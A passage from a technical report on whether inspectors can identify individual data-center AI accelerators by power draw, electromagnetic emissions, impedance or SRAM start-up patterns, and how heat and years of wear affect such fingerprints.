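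Even so, speed does little to identify a chip. If H100s differ in speed by 5 percent and repeated readings of one chip differ by 1 percent, speed divides the 384 GPUs into about five groups of 77. Adding clock speed would hardly help, because it nearly determines running time. The two had a correlation of −0.99 on the largest cluster in the 2022 study.

Some of the spread also comes from the chip's surroundings. Golden and colleagues found clock speeds 500 megahertz apart among A100s, with a power difference of 140 watts, and traced 76 percent of the frequency changes in a repeated test to software thermal limits. Ujeniya and colleagues found that hotter GPUs ran slower among air-cooled A100s but not among water-cooled H100s. Moving a GPU to a cooler rack could therefore change its reading.

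### Recognizing computers by their power draw

In *The Finger in the Power* (2023), Botvinnik, Laor and colleagues tested whether power draw identifies individual computers. They used 291 PCs and servers in six groups of identical machines. Their program ran 455 different processor instructions and read the energy used by each from a counter built into the processor. The whole measurement took about 7 seconds. A classifier trained on earlier readings picked the right machine 76 percent of the time among 17 desktop PCs and 55 percent of the time among 123 servers. Random guessing would have been right 5.9 and 0.8 percent of the time, respectively.

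A few instructions supplied most of the information. With fewer than 10 of the 455 instructions, accuracy was still 63 percent for the desktops and 44 percent for the servers. Most of the desktop errors were mix-ups between machines in the same small cluster, where power draw was similar, as one would expect if the readings contained only a few independent numbers.

Accuracy also dropped quickly for the servers, from 55 percent on the first day to 30 percent eight days later. In a test of 16 desktops eight months after training, accuracy without temperature data was 28.5 percent, compared with 6.25 percent from guessing.

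Adding temperature data raised the servers' first-day accuracy from 26 to 55 percent. The classifier may have used the data to correct for leakage, but a server in a warm part of a rack tends to stay warm, so it may also have used temperature as a clue to each server's position.

Another test casts doubt on whether the signal comes from random variation in the chip. Each core of a processor has its own random variation, so a fingerprint of one core should not work on another. But on the desktops, accuracy was 62 to 65 percent whether the classifier was tested on the core it was trained on or on a different one. A separate classifier could tell two cores apart on only one machine.

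The signal must therefore come mostly from something the cores share, which could be the rest of the processor, the energy counter or the computer around it. Botvinnik and colleagues acknowledge that noise on the power supply, and even other computers on the same power network, can affect the readings. They do not establish how much each source contributes. Swapping processors between machines, as Laor and colleagues did in their GPU study, would show how much of the fingerprint moves with the chip.

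*CPU-Print*, a 2025 poster by Goswami, Venugopalan and colleagues, infers power draw from changes in clock speed, much as its coauthor Swift did in the processor test described earlier. This method avoids the energy counter, which only privileged software has been able to read since 2020. The poster gives nearly the same numbers of recordings and devices, but its best accuracy at judging whether two recordings match is 88 percent, not 95.

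The reported scores for the best classifier are inconsistent. It found every true match, so the 12 percent of pairs it got wrong must all be false matches. A precision of 90 percent means nine true matches for each false one, so true matches alone would make up 108 percent of the pairs. Unless the scores come from different sets of pairs, at least one is wrong.

### What an inspector could measure on an accelerator

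An accelerator's power sensor cannot separate leakage from the power used for computing. The vendors' tools in the 2022 study took at most one reading per millisecond. An H100 runs through more than a million clock cycles in that time, so the tools show only averages.

An inspector could still estimate leakage by running the same calculation at two clock speeds and one fixed voltage, because switching power rises in proportion to clock speed and leakage does not. If a chip draws 300 watts at 1.0 gigahertz and 400 watts at 1.5 gigahertz, each 0.1 gigahertz adds 20 watts, and extrapolating to zero clock speed gives 100 watts of leakage. Independent errors of 1 percent in the two readings would shift that estimate by about 12 watts. The chip would also have to stay at the same temperature despite the extra 100 watts of heat, and the inspector would need a way to keep it from adjusting its own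 voltage.

Factory leakage records, if they exist, could serve as enrollment data, as could records of disabled units. Manufacturers have good reasons to measure leakage, since it reveals defects and affects how they sort chips by power. Nvidia does not appear to have said publicly whether it keeps a leakage value for each accelerator. The records might hold only a few numbers per chip. Leakage also changes with wear, and the factory's test temperature and voltage would differ from those in a server.

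The holder can change what the inspector reads. The driver reports the power draw, so the holder could falsify it like a serial number. An administrator can also make a fast chip imitate a slow one by limiting its clock speed, as Golden and colleagues did when they held some GPUs at 1,200 megahertz to simulate degraded hardware. Making a slow chip faster is harder, but better cooling reduces leakage and leaves more power for computing.

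Someone could also tamper with the circuit board. Many graphics cards measure current by the voltage across a tiny resistor, and soldering an equal resistor in parallel with it halves the reading. An inspector could avoid relying on a falsified sensor or driver by putting their own meter on the power cable, but its reading would also include the power used by the memory, the voltage regulators and everything else on the board.

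## Can electromagnetic emissions identify a chip?

Researchers have recognized individual microcontrollers and laptops in the laboratory by the electromagnetic fields their circuits give off. The method suits an inspector who distrusts the chip's holder, because the reading comes from the inspector's own probe, not the chip's power sensor or driver. Its main weakness is that a probe picks up the field from any nearby current. On one laptop, the strongest field came from the processor's power supply, not the processor.

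### How a working chip radiates

When a logic gate changes its output, it charges or discharges the wire that follows it with a short pulse of current, which creates a changing magnetic field. Cobb, Temple and colleagues name two further sources in their 2013 patent application, *Intrinsic Physical Layer Authentication of Integrated Circuits*: the momentary short circuit inside a gate as it switches, and gates that change several times before they settle. Process variation alters the height and timing of the pulses, because a transistor with a lower threshold voltage switches sooner and passes more current.

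A near-field probe is often a small loop of wire that the tester holds within a few millimeters of the chip. The field induces a voltage in the loop:

V = 2π × f × B × A

B is the field's strength, f is its frequency, and A is the loop's area. A 1-square-millimeter loop in a 1-microtesla field produces about 0.6 millivolts at 100 megahertz, but only 6 nanovolts at 1 kilohertz. Researchers who study low-frequency fields therefore use a sensor that measures field strength directly.

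Current flows in and out of the chip, so the fields from the two directions partly cancel. At a distance, the field of such a small loop of current weakens with the cube of the distance, so the field is 125 times weaker at a probe 5 millimeters away than at one 1 millimeter away. A probe touching the package therefore responds mainly to the circuits beneath it, while a power meter measures the whole chip's total power. Fast signals also reach a probe more easily than a power meter. Greene, Khan and colleagues explain in *Heterogeneous IC Component Identification via EM Side-channels* that the circuits that steady the supply voltage inside a package filter out rapid changes before they reach the outside connections.

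### From a recording to a match

Stone (2016), in *Comparison of Radio Frequency Distinct Native Attribute and Matched Filtering Techniques*, a thesis at the US Air Force Institute of Technology, applied the usual five processing steps to ten MSP430 microcontrollers. Eight served as enrolled chips, and the other two, from an older revision of the same chip, served as impostors.

1. Run a fixed program. Each chip executed the same nine instructions from an encryption routine, which took 16 clock cycles.
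2. Record the field. A probe rested on the package while an oscilloscope took a billion samples a second. To choose the spot, Stone scanned a grid of 25 by 25 positions on three of the chips and took the position where their signals differed most.
3. Align the recordings. A pulse on one of the chip's pins marked the start. Software then subtracted each recording's average and scaled all recordings to the same power, which reduced the effect of small shifts in the probe.
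4. Extract features. Software cut the recording into 32 equal parts. For each part, and for the whole, it calculated the signal's amplitude, phase and frequency from moment to moment and summarized each with four statistics that describe its spread and shape. This gave 33 × 3 × 4 = 396 numbers.
5. Classify. From 1,000 recordings of each chip, a program learned which combinations of the 396 numbers best separate the chips. It assigned each new recording to the chip with the closest average.

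The Air Force researchers call this set of numbers an RF-DNA fingerprint, short for radio-frequency distinct native attribute. Using these fingerprints, Stone's program identified the right chip in 75.7 percent of the test recordings, compared with 12.5 percent for random guessing. Accuracy for individual chips ranged from 57 to 97 percent. Matching the raw waveform against a stored template was less accurate, at 52.5 percent.

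Stone also tested one-to-one verification and reported the equal error rate, which is the error rate at the threshold where false matches and false rejections are equally common. It averaged 16.2 percent among the eight enrolled chips and was below 10 percent for only one of them. For the two impostors it averaged 14.2 and 18.4 percent. These results are from the best conditions tested, with a signal 1,000 times as powerful as the noise Stone added.

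Taking a board out of the fixture and putting it back changed the readings, often so much that Stone could tell which session a recording came from. Stone therefore recorded each chip in five sessions and trained the program on recordings from all five. An inspector who returns a year after enrollment would be recording a new session that isn't in the training data, so 75.7 percent is probably too optimistic for that situation.

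Differences in clock speed may also have contributed to the fingerprint. These microcontrollers generate their own clock signal, and their average clock cycle ranged from 943.6 to 955.4 nanoseconds across the ten chips. Accuracy was better when Stone cut the recordings into equal lengths of time than when the cuts followed the clock ticks, as one would expect if clock speed helped to identify the chips. An accelerator normally takes its timing from a far more precise quartz reference, so its clock speed would be much less useful for identifying it.

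Earlier results from the same institute were far better. *Physical layer identification of embedded devices using RF-DNA fingerprinting* (Cobb, Garcia and colleagues, 2010) reported 90 to 100 percent accuracy in identifying chips with the same part number and from the same production lot, when the signal was at least 16 times as powerful as the noise. A 2012 journal article by Cobb, Laspe and colleagues, also titled *Intrinsic Physical Layer Authentication of Integrated Circuits*, reported more than 99.5 percent accuracy on 40 nearly identical chips and an equal error rate below 0.05 percent. According to Stone, these were PIC24 microcontrollers. The team did not modify the chips, so the fingerprints were intrinsic.

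A test on 40 chips, like the one on 24 H200s, is weak evidence of how often another chip would resemble one of those tested. Stone's microcontroller was a different model and the recordings were very short, and either difference could explain part of the gap between 99.5 and 75.7 percent. A good result on one model doesn't guarantee a good result on another, so each model of accelerator would need its own trial.

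### Thirty identical laptops

*DeMiCPU* (Cheng, Ji and colleagues, 2019) used much slower magnetic fields, below 100 kilohertz. Computer makers suppress fast emissions because they interfere with other equipment, but they usually leave slow magnetic fields alone because these fade within a short distance. The team placed a magnetic sensor on the surface of a laptop or phone and ran a program that looped endlessly on every processor thread to keep the processor at full load. The program first switched the load on and off twice within a tenth of a second to mark the start, and the sensor then recorded for half a second.

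The researchers tested 70 laptops and 20 phones. Thirty of the laptops were ThinkPad T430s with the same processor model and operating system, and on those, precision and recall were both 98.6 percent. Precision is the share of accepted readings that came from the claimed device, and recall is the share of a device's own readings that the program accepts. Ji, Cheng and colleagues (2021), in *Device Fingerprinting with Magnetic Induction Signals Radiated by CPU Modules*, raised both figures to 99.8 percent with a new way of extracting features. Enrolling each device took 20 recordings, or about ten seconds.

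The extended study also tested whether the fingerprint survives changes in the measurement:

| What the team changed | Range | Result |
|---|---|---|
| Processor temperature | Enrolled at 65 °C, tested at 43 to 90 °C | No errors |
| Sensor position | Up to 8 millimeters from the enrolled spot | Above 99% |
| Operating system | Enrolled on one, tested on four | No errors |
| Sampling rate | 100 readings per second instead of up to 200,000 | At least 99.3% |
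| Time | One laptop, five occasions over two days | Similar spectra |
| Place | One laptop, one spot in a lab and two in a home | Similar spectra |

The first three tests used a random sample of at most ten devices. Most of these were probably different models, which are easier to tell apart than identical laptops. The system also discarded any reading in which the processor's clock speed dropped, so the temperature result applies only at a constant speed. The experiments spanned six months, but Ji and colleagues acknowledge that aging could change the fingerprint over years. They left the effect of firmware updates to future work.

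Unlike Tee and Happel, Ji and colleagues also tested impostors that were not enrolled. They enrolled 85 devices, presented the remaining 5 as impostors, and repeated the experiment ten times with a new random choice of impostors. On average, the program rejected the impostors 99.3 percent of the time, a false match rate of 0.7 percent. Only about one in nine of these comparisons would have involved two devices of the same model. If all the false matches came from those comparisons, the rate among devices of the same model would be about 6 percent.

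Ji and colleagues also recorded the fields of five devices and replayed each recording ten times through a handmade coil, but none of the replays matched. That rules out a crude forgery, though a state laboratory would have better equipment.

### The power supply as part of the fingerprint

On a ThinkPad T440p, the field was strongest above the S and D keys. When the researchers took the laptop apart, they found two inductors directly underneath. These coils belong to the converter that lowers the supply voltage for the processor, and all of the processor's current flows through them.

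Cheng and colleagues swapped the processors of two T440p laptops and measured the magnetic spectra of all four combinations of processor and board. All four spectra differed, so the team concluded that the fingerprint comes from the processor and its converter together. In the browser study by Laor and colleagues, by contrast, the identification moved with the processor. Cheng's test involved only two laptops and does not show how much each part contributed.

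An inductor can easily differ from its twin by more than two chips of one model do. The current through it rises and falls each time the converter switches, and the size of this ripple is:

ΔI = Vout × (1 − Vout / Vin) / (L × f)

Vin and Vout are the converter's input and output voltages, L is the inductance and f is the switching frequency. For example, a converter that turns 12 volts into 0.8 volts with a 150-nanohenry inductor at 500 kilohertz has a ripple of 10 amperes. If the inductor is 10 percent below its labeled value, which is within the normal tolerance for many such parts, the ripple rises to 11 amperes. Two boards with identical chips would then radiate differently because of their inductors.

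A genuine accelerator could therefore fail its check after a technician replaces a failed inductor. A chip soldered onto a new board could lose its fingerprint, and a different chip on the old board could show part of the original chip's fingerprint. This may matter less for data-center accelerators than for laptops, because Nvidia sells many data-center accelerators as modules, on which the GPU package and its voltage regulators share one small board. A holder who diverts accelerators would normally ship whole modules, so their fingerprints would go with them. The fingerprint would still identify the module rather than the chip, though, and a holder with the right soldering equipment could separate the two.

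### Recognizing a model is a different task

Many emission studies aim to recognize a chip's design, usually to catch counterfeits. Stern, Botero and colleagues (2018) use emissions from the network that distributes a chip's clock signal. The network's layout is part of the design, and its emissions can also help reveal which factory made the chip. In a conference paper, *Identification of Counterfeit Integrated Circuits using a Low-Cost Near-Field Microprobe Scanning Setup*, Koegel, Brand and colleagues (2025) use inexpensive scanning equipment to identify counterfeits. Stone cites marketing material in which the company Nokomis claims that its emission scanner correctly sorted 40 microcontrollers and 7 other chips into genuine and counterfeit in blind trials.

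Like the Trojan detectors described earlier, these methods work best when all genuine chips look the same, so an inspector using them would accept any genuine H100 in place of the enrolled one.

*EM fingerprints* (Kolias, Barbara and colleagues, 2020), a study with the Idaho National Laboratory, comes closer to the inspector's problem. It proposes that network administrators record each device's emissions at installation, then compare new readings against them in routine checks to detect substituted chips. The abstract reports "near-perfect accuracy" but gives no device counts or error rates. It also does not specify whether the substitutes were the same model as the originals, so it is unclear whether the system recognized individual chips or only noticed a different model.

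Adding a purpose-built circuit to future chips could make the differences between individual chips stronger. *Towards a robust and efficient EM based authentication* describes a circuit whose emissions vary with process variation. The paper reports measurements on several FPGA boards and a fingerprint that remained stable after aging.

### Measuring impedance from outside

An inspector could also send a signal into the board instead of waiting for the chip to emit one. Power reaches a die through a chain of parts: the voltage regulator, capacitors on the board, the package wiring and the die's own capacitance. The chain's impedance, or opposition to alternating current, changes with frequency. A tester feeds a weak sine wave into the supply connection, sweeps its frequency and records how much of the wave returns, which gives a curve with peaks and dips.

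Roughly speaking, the regulator and the large capacitors shape the curve at low frequencies, and the package and die shape it only at tens of megahertz and above. The inductance L of the package and the capacitance C of the die resonate at:

f = 1 / (2π × √(L × C))

With illustrative values of 5 picohenries and 500 nanofarads, the resonance lies near 100 megahertz. If process variation gave one die 1 percent more capacitance than another, its resonance would be about 0.5 megahertz lower. A good instrument could detect that shift. But the resonant frequency is a single number for the whole die, and like total leakage it would sort chips into rough groups at best. The rest of the curve depends mostly on the board.

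That makes impedance well suited to detecting changes to a board. Mosavirik, Schaumont and colleagues (2022) aim to find spy chips, counterfeit parts, and components that someone has added or removed in *Toward High-Confidence System-Level Tamper Detection using Impedance Sensing*. *SilGeo*, a thesis at the University of Waterloo, uses abrupt changes in impedance within a device as a hardware fingerprint to judge whether the device is authentic. Neither goal requires telling apart two genuine chips of the same model, so this work does not show that impedance can do that. An inspector might still use impedance alongside a chip fingerprint to check whether anyone has reworked the board since enrollment.

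### What would change on an accelerator

A modern accelerator differs from a microcontroller in most of the ways that affect a probe's measurements, including clock speed. Stone's chips ran at about 1 megahertz, so the oscilloscope took roughly 950 samples in each clock cycle. For an accelerator running at 1.8 gigahertz, the same detail would require 1.7 trillion samples a second, more than any ordinary oscilloscope can take. An inspector could repeat a short program many times and combine the recordings, but only if each repetition started at exactly the same point in the clock cycle.

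The number of transistors is a bigger problem. An H100 has 80 billion, and when all its SMs work at once, the random differences between transistors largely average out, as they do in total leakage. The inspector could reduce this averaging by running a program on one SM at a time. This would give 132 readings from one probe position, and comparing them would cancel much of the error from placing the probe slightly differently. However, the strength of each reading would depend on where the active SM sits on the die, so the readings would also reveal which SMs the factory had disabled. The inspector would then face the same ambiguity as with the timing races.

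Cooling hardware limits where the probe can go, because a metal cold plate or heat sink covers the package and the chip cannot run at full load without it. Fields penetrate copper less deeply as the frequency rises, to about 2 millimeters at 1 kilohertz but only 0.007 millimeters at 100 megahertz. A copper plate 3 millimeters thick would let through roughly a fifth of a 1-kilohertz field and practically nothing at 100 megahertz. It would therefore block the fast signals that carry the most information about the transistors and let through some of the slow ones, to which the power supply contributes heavily.

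Greene and colleagues faced a milder version of this problem on a development board for the Zynq UltraScale+, a chip that combines processors with programmable logic. A heat sink covered the top, so they placed their probes on the back of the board, where they could perfectly separate the emissions of the processor, the Ethernet controller and a serial port. But they were distinguishing parts of the system by function, not one chip from another of the same model. On an accelerator module, the board's many copper layers would weaken high-frequency fields as a cold plate does, and there may be no room for a probe between the module and the server's main board.

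Packages with several dies also complicate identification. Nvidia's Blackwell package holds two GPU dies next to its stacks of memory, and a slow magnetic sensor would record their combined field. The inspector could load one GPU die while the other idles, but the idle die would still draw leakage current and its clock might still run. Each die would need its own enrollment record.

Interference from neighboring machines is probably the easier problem. If the probe is 5 millimeters from the circuit of interest and the next GPU is 100 millimeters away, the neighbor's field is about 8,000 times weaker for a source of the same strength. Interference through the shared power supply is harder to avoid, because a sudden load change on one GPU shifts the input voltage of the others. The inspector would want the rest of the server idle and the tested GPU's clock speed fixed during a reading.

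Most of these difficulties would shrink if the inspector took the module out of the server and ran it on a test stand that has a fixed probe and a cooling plate with a gap for it. The stand would have to hold each module in the same position at enrollment and at every later check, because Stone's readings changed whenever a board left its fixture. Each accelerator would be out of service during its test, so inspectors would probably check a random sample of modules on each visit.

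## Does a fingerprint survive temperature changes and years of use?

SRAM start-up patterns probably survive both. In the tests below, heat or wear changed up to about a fifth of a memory's start-up bits, while memories on different chips differed in nearly half. Tests of fingerprints based on timing, power draw and emissions lasted only hours or months. As of December 2026, no published study appears to have followed a data-center accelerator's fingerprint through years of use.

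Temperature and supply voltage affect a reading only temporarily, so an inspector can bring a chip back to its enrollment temperature, but wear changes the reading lastingly and can't be undone. Maiti and Schaumont (2014) also distinguish reversible from lasting changes in *The Impact of Aging on a Physical Unclonable Function*, and note that researchers had studied the reversible ones well but paid too little attention to the lasting ones.

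### What heat and supply voltage do to each signal

Heat speeds a transistor up by lowering its threshold voltage and slows it down by making electrons scatter more often in the silicon. Suppose a chip warms from 47 to 87 °C, its thresholds fall by 1 millivolt per degree, and scattering alone would lengthen every delay by 15 percent. By the alpha-power law, a gate whose threshold starts at 0.30 volts becomes about 3 percent slower with a 0.75-volt supply, but at 0.65 volts the two effects cancel. The same warming can therefore shift an accelerator's timing by different amounts, depending on the voltage set for its workload.

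Most of this change is common to the whole die, so comparing two parts of the die removes it. For example, a second gate with a threshold of 0.31 volts has a delay 3.0 percent longer than the first gate's when the chip is cool and 2.7 percent longer when it is hot. Each delay changes by about 3 percent, but their ratio changes by only 0.2 percent.

Uneven heating does more harm. If a busy SM nearby warms only one of the two gates by 10 degrees, that gate slows by 0.8 percent, which changes the ratio over three times as much as heating the whole die by 40 degrees did. Neither a ratio nor a subtraction can correct this, because the inspector can't tell from the reading whether a gate is inherently slow or just warm. The inspector can at least run the same program each time, so that the hot spots form in the same places.

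Supply voltage behaves similarly. A drop across the whole die mostly cancels in a ratio, as described earlier, but a local drop does not. The voltage also depends on the circuit board. In *System-Level Counterfeit Detection Using On-Chip Ring Oscillator Array*, Wang, Han and Tehranipoor (2019) measured the voltage reaching ring oscillators on 30 boards from one production lot. It varied by 1.8 percent between boards in ordinary operation, and by 39.8 percent when the chip's clock matched a resonance of the board. At 0.75 volts, 1.8 percent is about 14 millivolts, enough to change gate delays by roughly 2 percent. Moving a chip to a new board could therefore change its speed slightly.

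Leakage is much more sensitive to temperature. In the earlier example, warming the chip by 10 kelvins raises its leakage by 58 percent. Comparing two regions of the die also helps here. If their thresholds differ by 10 millivolts, one leaks 1.29 times as much as the other before the warming and 1.28 times after. But if one region is 1 kelvin warmer than the other, the ratio shifts by about 5 percent.

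An accelerator's emissions depend on the current it draws, so they change with leakage, clock speed and voltage. Scaling all recordings to the same power, as Stone did with microcontrollers, removes a uniform change in signal strength but not changes in the signal's shape.

An SRAM cell is the best protected because it compares transistors that sit side by side, so a hot spot or a voltage drop affects both halves almost equally.

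### Start-up values in the cold and in the heat

Heat still changes some start-up values. The thresholds of two neighboring transistors don't fall by exactly the same amount, so a nearly balanced cell can start up with the opposite value. Electrical noise also grows with temperature. The table shows how many bits differed, on average, from a record made at the enrollment temperature.

| Study | Chips | Enrolled at | Colder | At enrollment temperature | Hotter |
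|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Schrijen and van der Leest, 2012 | Seven memory types, 65 to 180 nm, 8 to 40 of each | 20 °C | 6.0% to 14.8% at −40 °C | 2.8% to 4.8% | 6.5% to 10.5% at 80 °C |
| Zeinzinger and colleagues, 2026 | 14 STM32F401RE boards, 90 nm | 25 °C | 5.29% at 10 °C | 3.87% | 5.35% at 50 °C |
| Zeinzinger and colleagues, 2026 | 14 STM32F446RE boards, 90 nm | 25 °C | 6.79% at 10 °C | 4.24% | 7.72% at 50 °C |

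In the 2012 study, Schrijen and van der Leest's *Comparative analysis of SRAM memories used as PUF primitives*, the worst single reading came from a 130-nanometer memory at 80 °C, where 20.5 percent of the bits differed from the record. Different chips with that memory differed in 45.1 percent of their bits on average, with a standard deviation of 2.3 points. Even a pair of chips four standard deviations closer than average would differ in about 36 percent, so a threshold of 28 percent would still tell them apart. Raising or lowering the supply voltage by 10 percent made no noticeable difference. Schrijen and van der Leest had expected this because the cells settle during the first half of the voltage rise, before the supply reaches its final level.

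Errors depend more on how far the temperature is from the enrollment temperature than on the temperature itself. Zeinzinger and colleagues therefore expect errors to keep rising beyond the range they tested. Their two boards belong to the same product family, yet errors on one model reached 11.4 percent at 50 °C and rarely exceeded 6.5 percent on the other, so an inspector can't assume that one accelerator model will behave like its predecessor. The boards' built-in temperature sensors also varied substantially from one reading to the next, so using them to correct for temperature would add error.

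Fingerprints look more stable on newer chips. Masoumian, Selimis and colleagues (2022), in *Reliability Analysis of FinFET-Based SRAM PUFs*, measured chips with fin-shaped transistors, the type used in the H100, between 0 and 85 °C. At most 14 percent of the bits changed on a 16-nanometer Nvidia chip, 10 percent on a 14-nanometer NXP chip and 11 percent on a 7-nanometer Xilinx chip. Temperature itself had little effect. Heat raises the noise but also tends to enlarge the mismatch between transistors, and the team concluded that the two effects roughly cancel.

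The Nvidia chip came from a Jetson TX2, a small computer for robots and similar devices, and the team did not say which of its memories they read. It is still the closest temperature test to an accelerator's SRAM. In the team's simulations, error rates were 1 to 3 percent for memory cells built for speed and 6 to 12 percent for low-power cells, so an accelerator that uses the faster cells might have fewer errors.

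### How transistors and wires wear

The most studied form of wear is bias temperature instability (BTI). While a voltage on the gate holds a transistor on, charges lodge in the thin insulating layer under the gate, and the threshold voltage rises. High temperature and high voltage speed this up. *Long-Term and Short-Term Transistor Aging in Deep Neural Networks* (2026) explains that a high duty cycle, the share of time the transistor spends under stress, does too. When the voltage is removed, some of the charge escapes and the transistor partly recovers.

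BTI slows over time. *Modeling and Analysis of Aging Impact on SRAM PUFs* (Masoumian, Maes et al., 2025) uses a model in which the threshold shift grows with the fourth root of time, so a chip reaches half of its ten-year shift after seven and a half months.

Hot-carrier damage happens when a transistor switches. The strong electric field between its ends accelerates some electrons so much that they lodge in the insulating layer. The damage is mostly permanent and grows with the number of times the transistor switches. Transistors that are off can suffer related damage if the full supply voltage is across them.

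In electromigration, flowing electrons push metal atoms along a wire, so the wire thins in places, its resistance rises, and it may eventually break. Supply wires are at greater risk than signal wires, where current flows back and forth and partly undoes the movement. By the standard formula, with a typical activation energy of 0.85 electronvolts, a wire at 85 °C wears about five times as fast as one at 65 °C. A thinner supply wire would lower the voltage in one region of the die, and comparisons within a die can't remove that kind of local change. Research on how fingerprints age has mostly dealt with transistors.

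Transistors age unequally, so an inspector can't subtract the effect of wear as they can with heat. In *Reliability improvement of SRAM PUFs based on a detailed experimental study* (2024), Santana-Andreo, Saraza-Canflanca and colleagues put 50 identical transistors through the same stress and measured notably different amounts of damage. Their results suggest that wear adds new random variation to the variation already present from manufacturing.

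### Why stored data can weaken a cell's preference

The data stored in an SRAM cell determine which of its transistors age. Each cell has two transistors that can connect an output to the supply voltage. At power-up, the one with the lower threshold voltage tends to turn on first. It stays on for as long as the cell holds its start-up value, so it ages while the other is off.

Suppose a cell's two competing transistors have thresholds of 300 and 312 millivolts. If the cell holds its start-up value for years and the first threshold rises by 20 millivolts to 320, the second transistor now has the lower threshold, so the cell starts up with the opposite value. If the cell instead holds the opposite value for years and the second threshold rises by the same amount to 332, the cell becomes more likely to start up with its original value.

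Maes and van der Leest (2014) ran an accelerated aging test on 65-nanometer memory in *Countering the effects of silicon aging on SRAM PUFs*. Many realistic patterns of stored data caused less harm than leaving the start-up values in place, and some made the start-up values more reliable over time.

An accelerator's caches hold changing data. If a cell stores 0 and 1 for equal times, both sides age at about the same rate, and only the random part of the wear remains. But if the cells in some region hold 0 most of the time, perhaps because firmware clears the memory and few programs use it, they all drift toward starting as 1, and the patterns of different chips become more alike. If 70 percent of the cells on every chip started as 1, two unrelated chips would differ in 42 percent of their bits instead of 50.

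### Long tests of start-up memory

The longest test under normal conditions lasted from February 2017 to February 2019. Wang, Selimis and colleagues switched 16 Arduino hobbyist boards on and off about every five seconds at room temperature and read each board's start-up values about 11 million times (*Long-term Continuous Assessment of SRAM PUF and Source of Random Numbers*, 2020).

| Study | Chips | Stress | Bits that differed at the start | Bits that differed at the end |
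|---|---|---|---|---|
| Maes and van der Leest, 2014 | 65 nm memory | Accelerated, equivalent to two years | 5.3% | 7.2% |
| Wang and colleagues, 2020 | 16 Arduino boards | Two years at room temperature | 2.49% | 2.97% |
| Santana-Andreo and colleagues, 2024 | 832 cells on a custom 65 nm chip | 10,000 seconds at 2.5 volts instead of 1.2 | 0.78% | 7.93%, then 5.33% after 14 days without power |
| Masoumian and colleagues, 2025 | Two boards with 14 nm chips, two memories on each | 18 weeks at 75 °C | 4% to 6% | Under 13% |

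The figures for Maes and van der Leest are as cited by Wang and colleagues. Errors grew more slowly on the Arduino boards, so Wang's team concluded that accelerated tests exaggerate the damage. But they compared different chips, so some of the gap may come from the hardware. The average difference between boards stayed at 46.8 percent throughout the two years.

Errors also grew faster in the first year than in the second. Wang and colleagues suggest this is because the boards kept storing their own start-up values. Once aging has made a cell about equally likely to start as 0 or 1, it sometimes starts with the opposite value, which ages its other transistor and pushes it back toward its original value. Ordinary data in an accelerator would not push cells back this way.

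The 14-nanometer result is the most relevant to accelerators and also the most worrying. Masoumian and colleagues report that the distance grew by 1 to 1.2 percent a month and compare this with 0.74 percent a month in the Arduino test, but the two figures are in different units. The Arduino figure is relative growth, and those boards gained only 0.02 percentage points a month. The 14-nanometer chips gained about one percentage point a month, roughly 50 times as much. Heat accounts for some of that difference, and the smaller transistors may too.

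The same paper projects an increase of at least 36 points over three years by extending the trend in a straight line. This projection is probably too pessimistic, because BTI slows over time. In the paper's simulation, about 17.5 percent of the cells needed correction after roughly three years.

Santana-Andreo and colleagues found that the stress affected individual cells differently, a difference that the averages don't show. Of the 788 cells that never made an error before the stress, 695 were unaffected, 43 were still damaged after two weeks without power, and 50 behaved erratically, with some recovering and then failing again. A few cells switched from always starting as 1 to always starting as 0.

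In their test, most of the recovery came in the first day and a half after the stress ended, so an accelerator measured right after a long training run could look more worn than the same accelerator measured after two days on a truck. The inspector would want a fixed rest period before each reading, including the one at enrollment.

### Wear that exposes a recycled chip

Researchers use wear to detect counterfeit parts. Some sellers take old chips from scrapped circuit boards and sell them as new. According to *Path-delay fingerprinting for identification of recovered ICs* (2012), such chips made up about 80 percent of counterfeits at the time. The paper proposes detecting them by their path delays.

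*Counterfeit Integrated Circuits* (Guin, Huang and colleagues, 2014) describes a method for detecting used chips by their path delays. An engineer uses simulation to choose paths according to how quickly they age, times those paths on new chips by clock sweeping, and then times them on the suspect chip under nearly identical conditions. If the suspect chip's delays fall outside the range of the new chips, it has probably been used. In simulation, one path slowed by about 10 percent after a year and 17 percent after four. In simulated 45-nanometer circuits, the method distinguished all the chips with three months of use from the new ones.

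A single path is not enough, because a fast chip that has aged can look like a slow chip that is new. *A Statistical and Circuit Based Technique for Counterfeit Detection in Existing ICs*, a Virginia Tech thesis, uses the relationship between several paths instead. It reports over 97 percent correct predictions in simulation. An invented example shows why the relationship helps:

| Chip | Path A | Path B | A divided by B |
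|---|---|---|---|
| Average chip, new | 500 ps | 500 ps | 1.00 |
| Slow chip, new | 525 ps | 525 ps | 1.00 |
| Fast chip, new | 475 ps | 475 ps | 1.00 |
| Fast chip after a year, with A 10% slower and B 4% slower | 522.5 ps | 494 ps | 1.06 |

Path A takes almost the same time on the used fast chip as on the new slow one, but the ratio distinguishes the two chips because the paths aged by different amounts.

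Guin and colleagues describe a test that combined 49 measurements of 313 real microprocessors, taken at five points during burn-in, a period of deliberate stress. The measurements included leakage current, top clock speed and lowest working voltage. A program trained only on data from half of the chips when they were new distinguished new chips from stressed ones without error. Burn-in may cause more uniform wear than years of varied work, so field results could be less clear-cut.

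This is a problem for an inspector who enrolled an accelerator when it was new, because the change that reveals that a chip has been used also moves it away from its record. Suppose the ratio of two path delays typically differs by 2 percent from one new chip to the next. In the table, a year of work changed that ratio by 6 percent, so the enrolled chip could end up farther from its own record than a new chip from the same factory would be.

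If all chips of a model wear in a similar way, the inspector could measure the average change across many accelerators with similar histories and subtract it, as with heat, leaving only the random part of the change. Wear can also help to catch a substitution. If an accelerator has supposedly run for three years but measures like a new one, somebody has probably replaced it.

### Accelerators that run hot for years

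The wear an inspector should expect depends partly on how long accelerators stay in service. In 2024 Tom's Hardware's *Datacenter GPU service life can be surprisingly short* reported an anonymous Google architect's estimate of one to three years, and noted that modern data-center GPUs dissipate 700 watts or more. Goedecke disputes that estimate in *AI GPUs probably live longer than three years* (2026). He points to the Titan supercomputer, where over 95 percent of the GPUs in the best-cooled part of the cabinets survived three years. He also cites the head of Amazon's cloud business, who said in February 2026 that the business had never retired an A100 server. Nvidia began making A100s in 2020.

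If Goedecke is right, enrollment records could be five or more years old when an inspector needs them. Wear also depended on location in the Titan data, where cold air entered at the bottom of each cabinet and GPUs higher up failed sooner. Two accelerators enrolled on the same day may have aged by different amounts, which makes a correction based on average aging less accurate.

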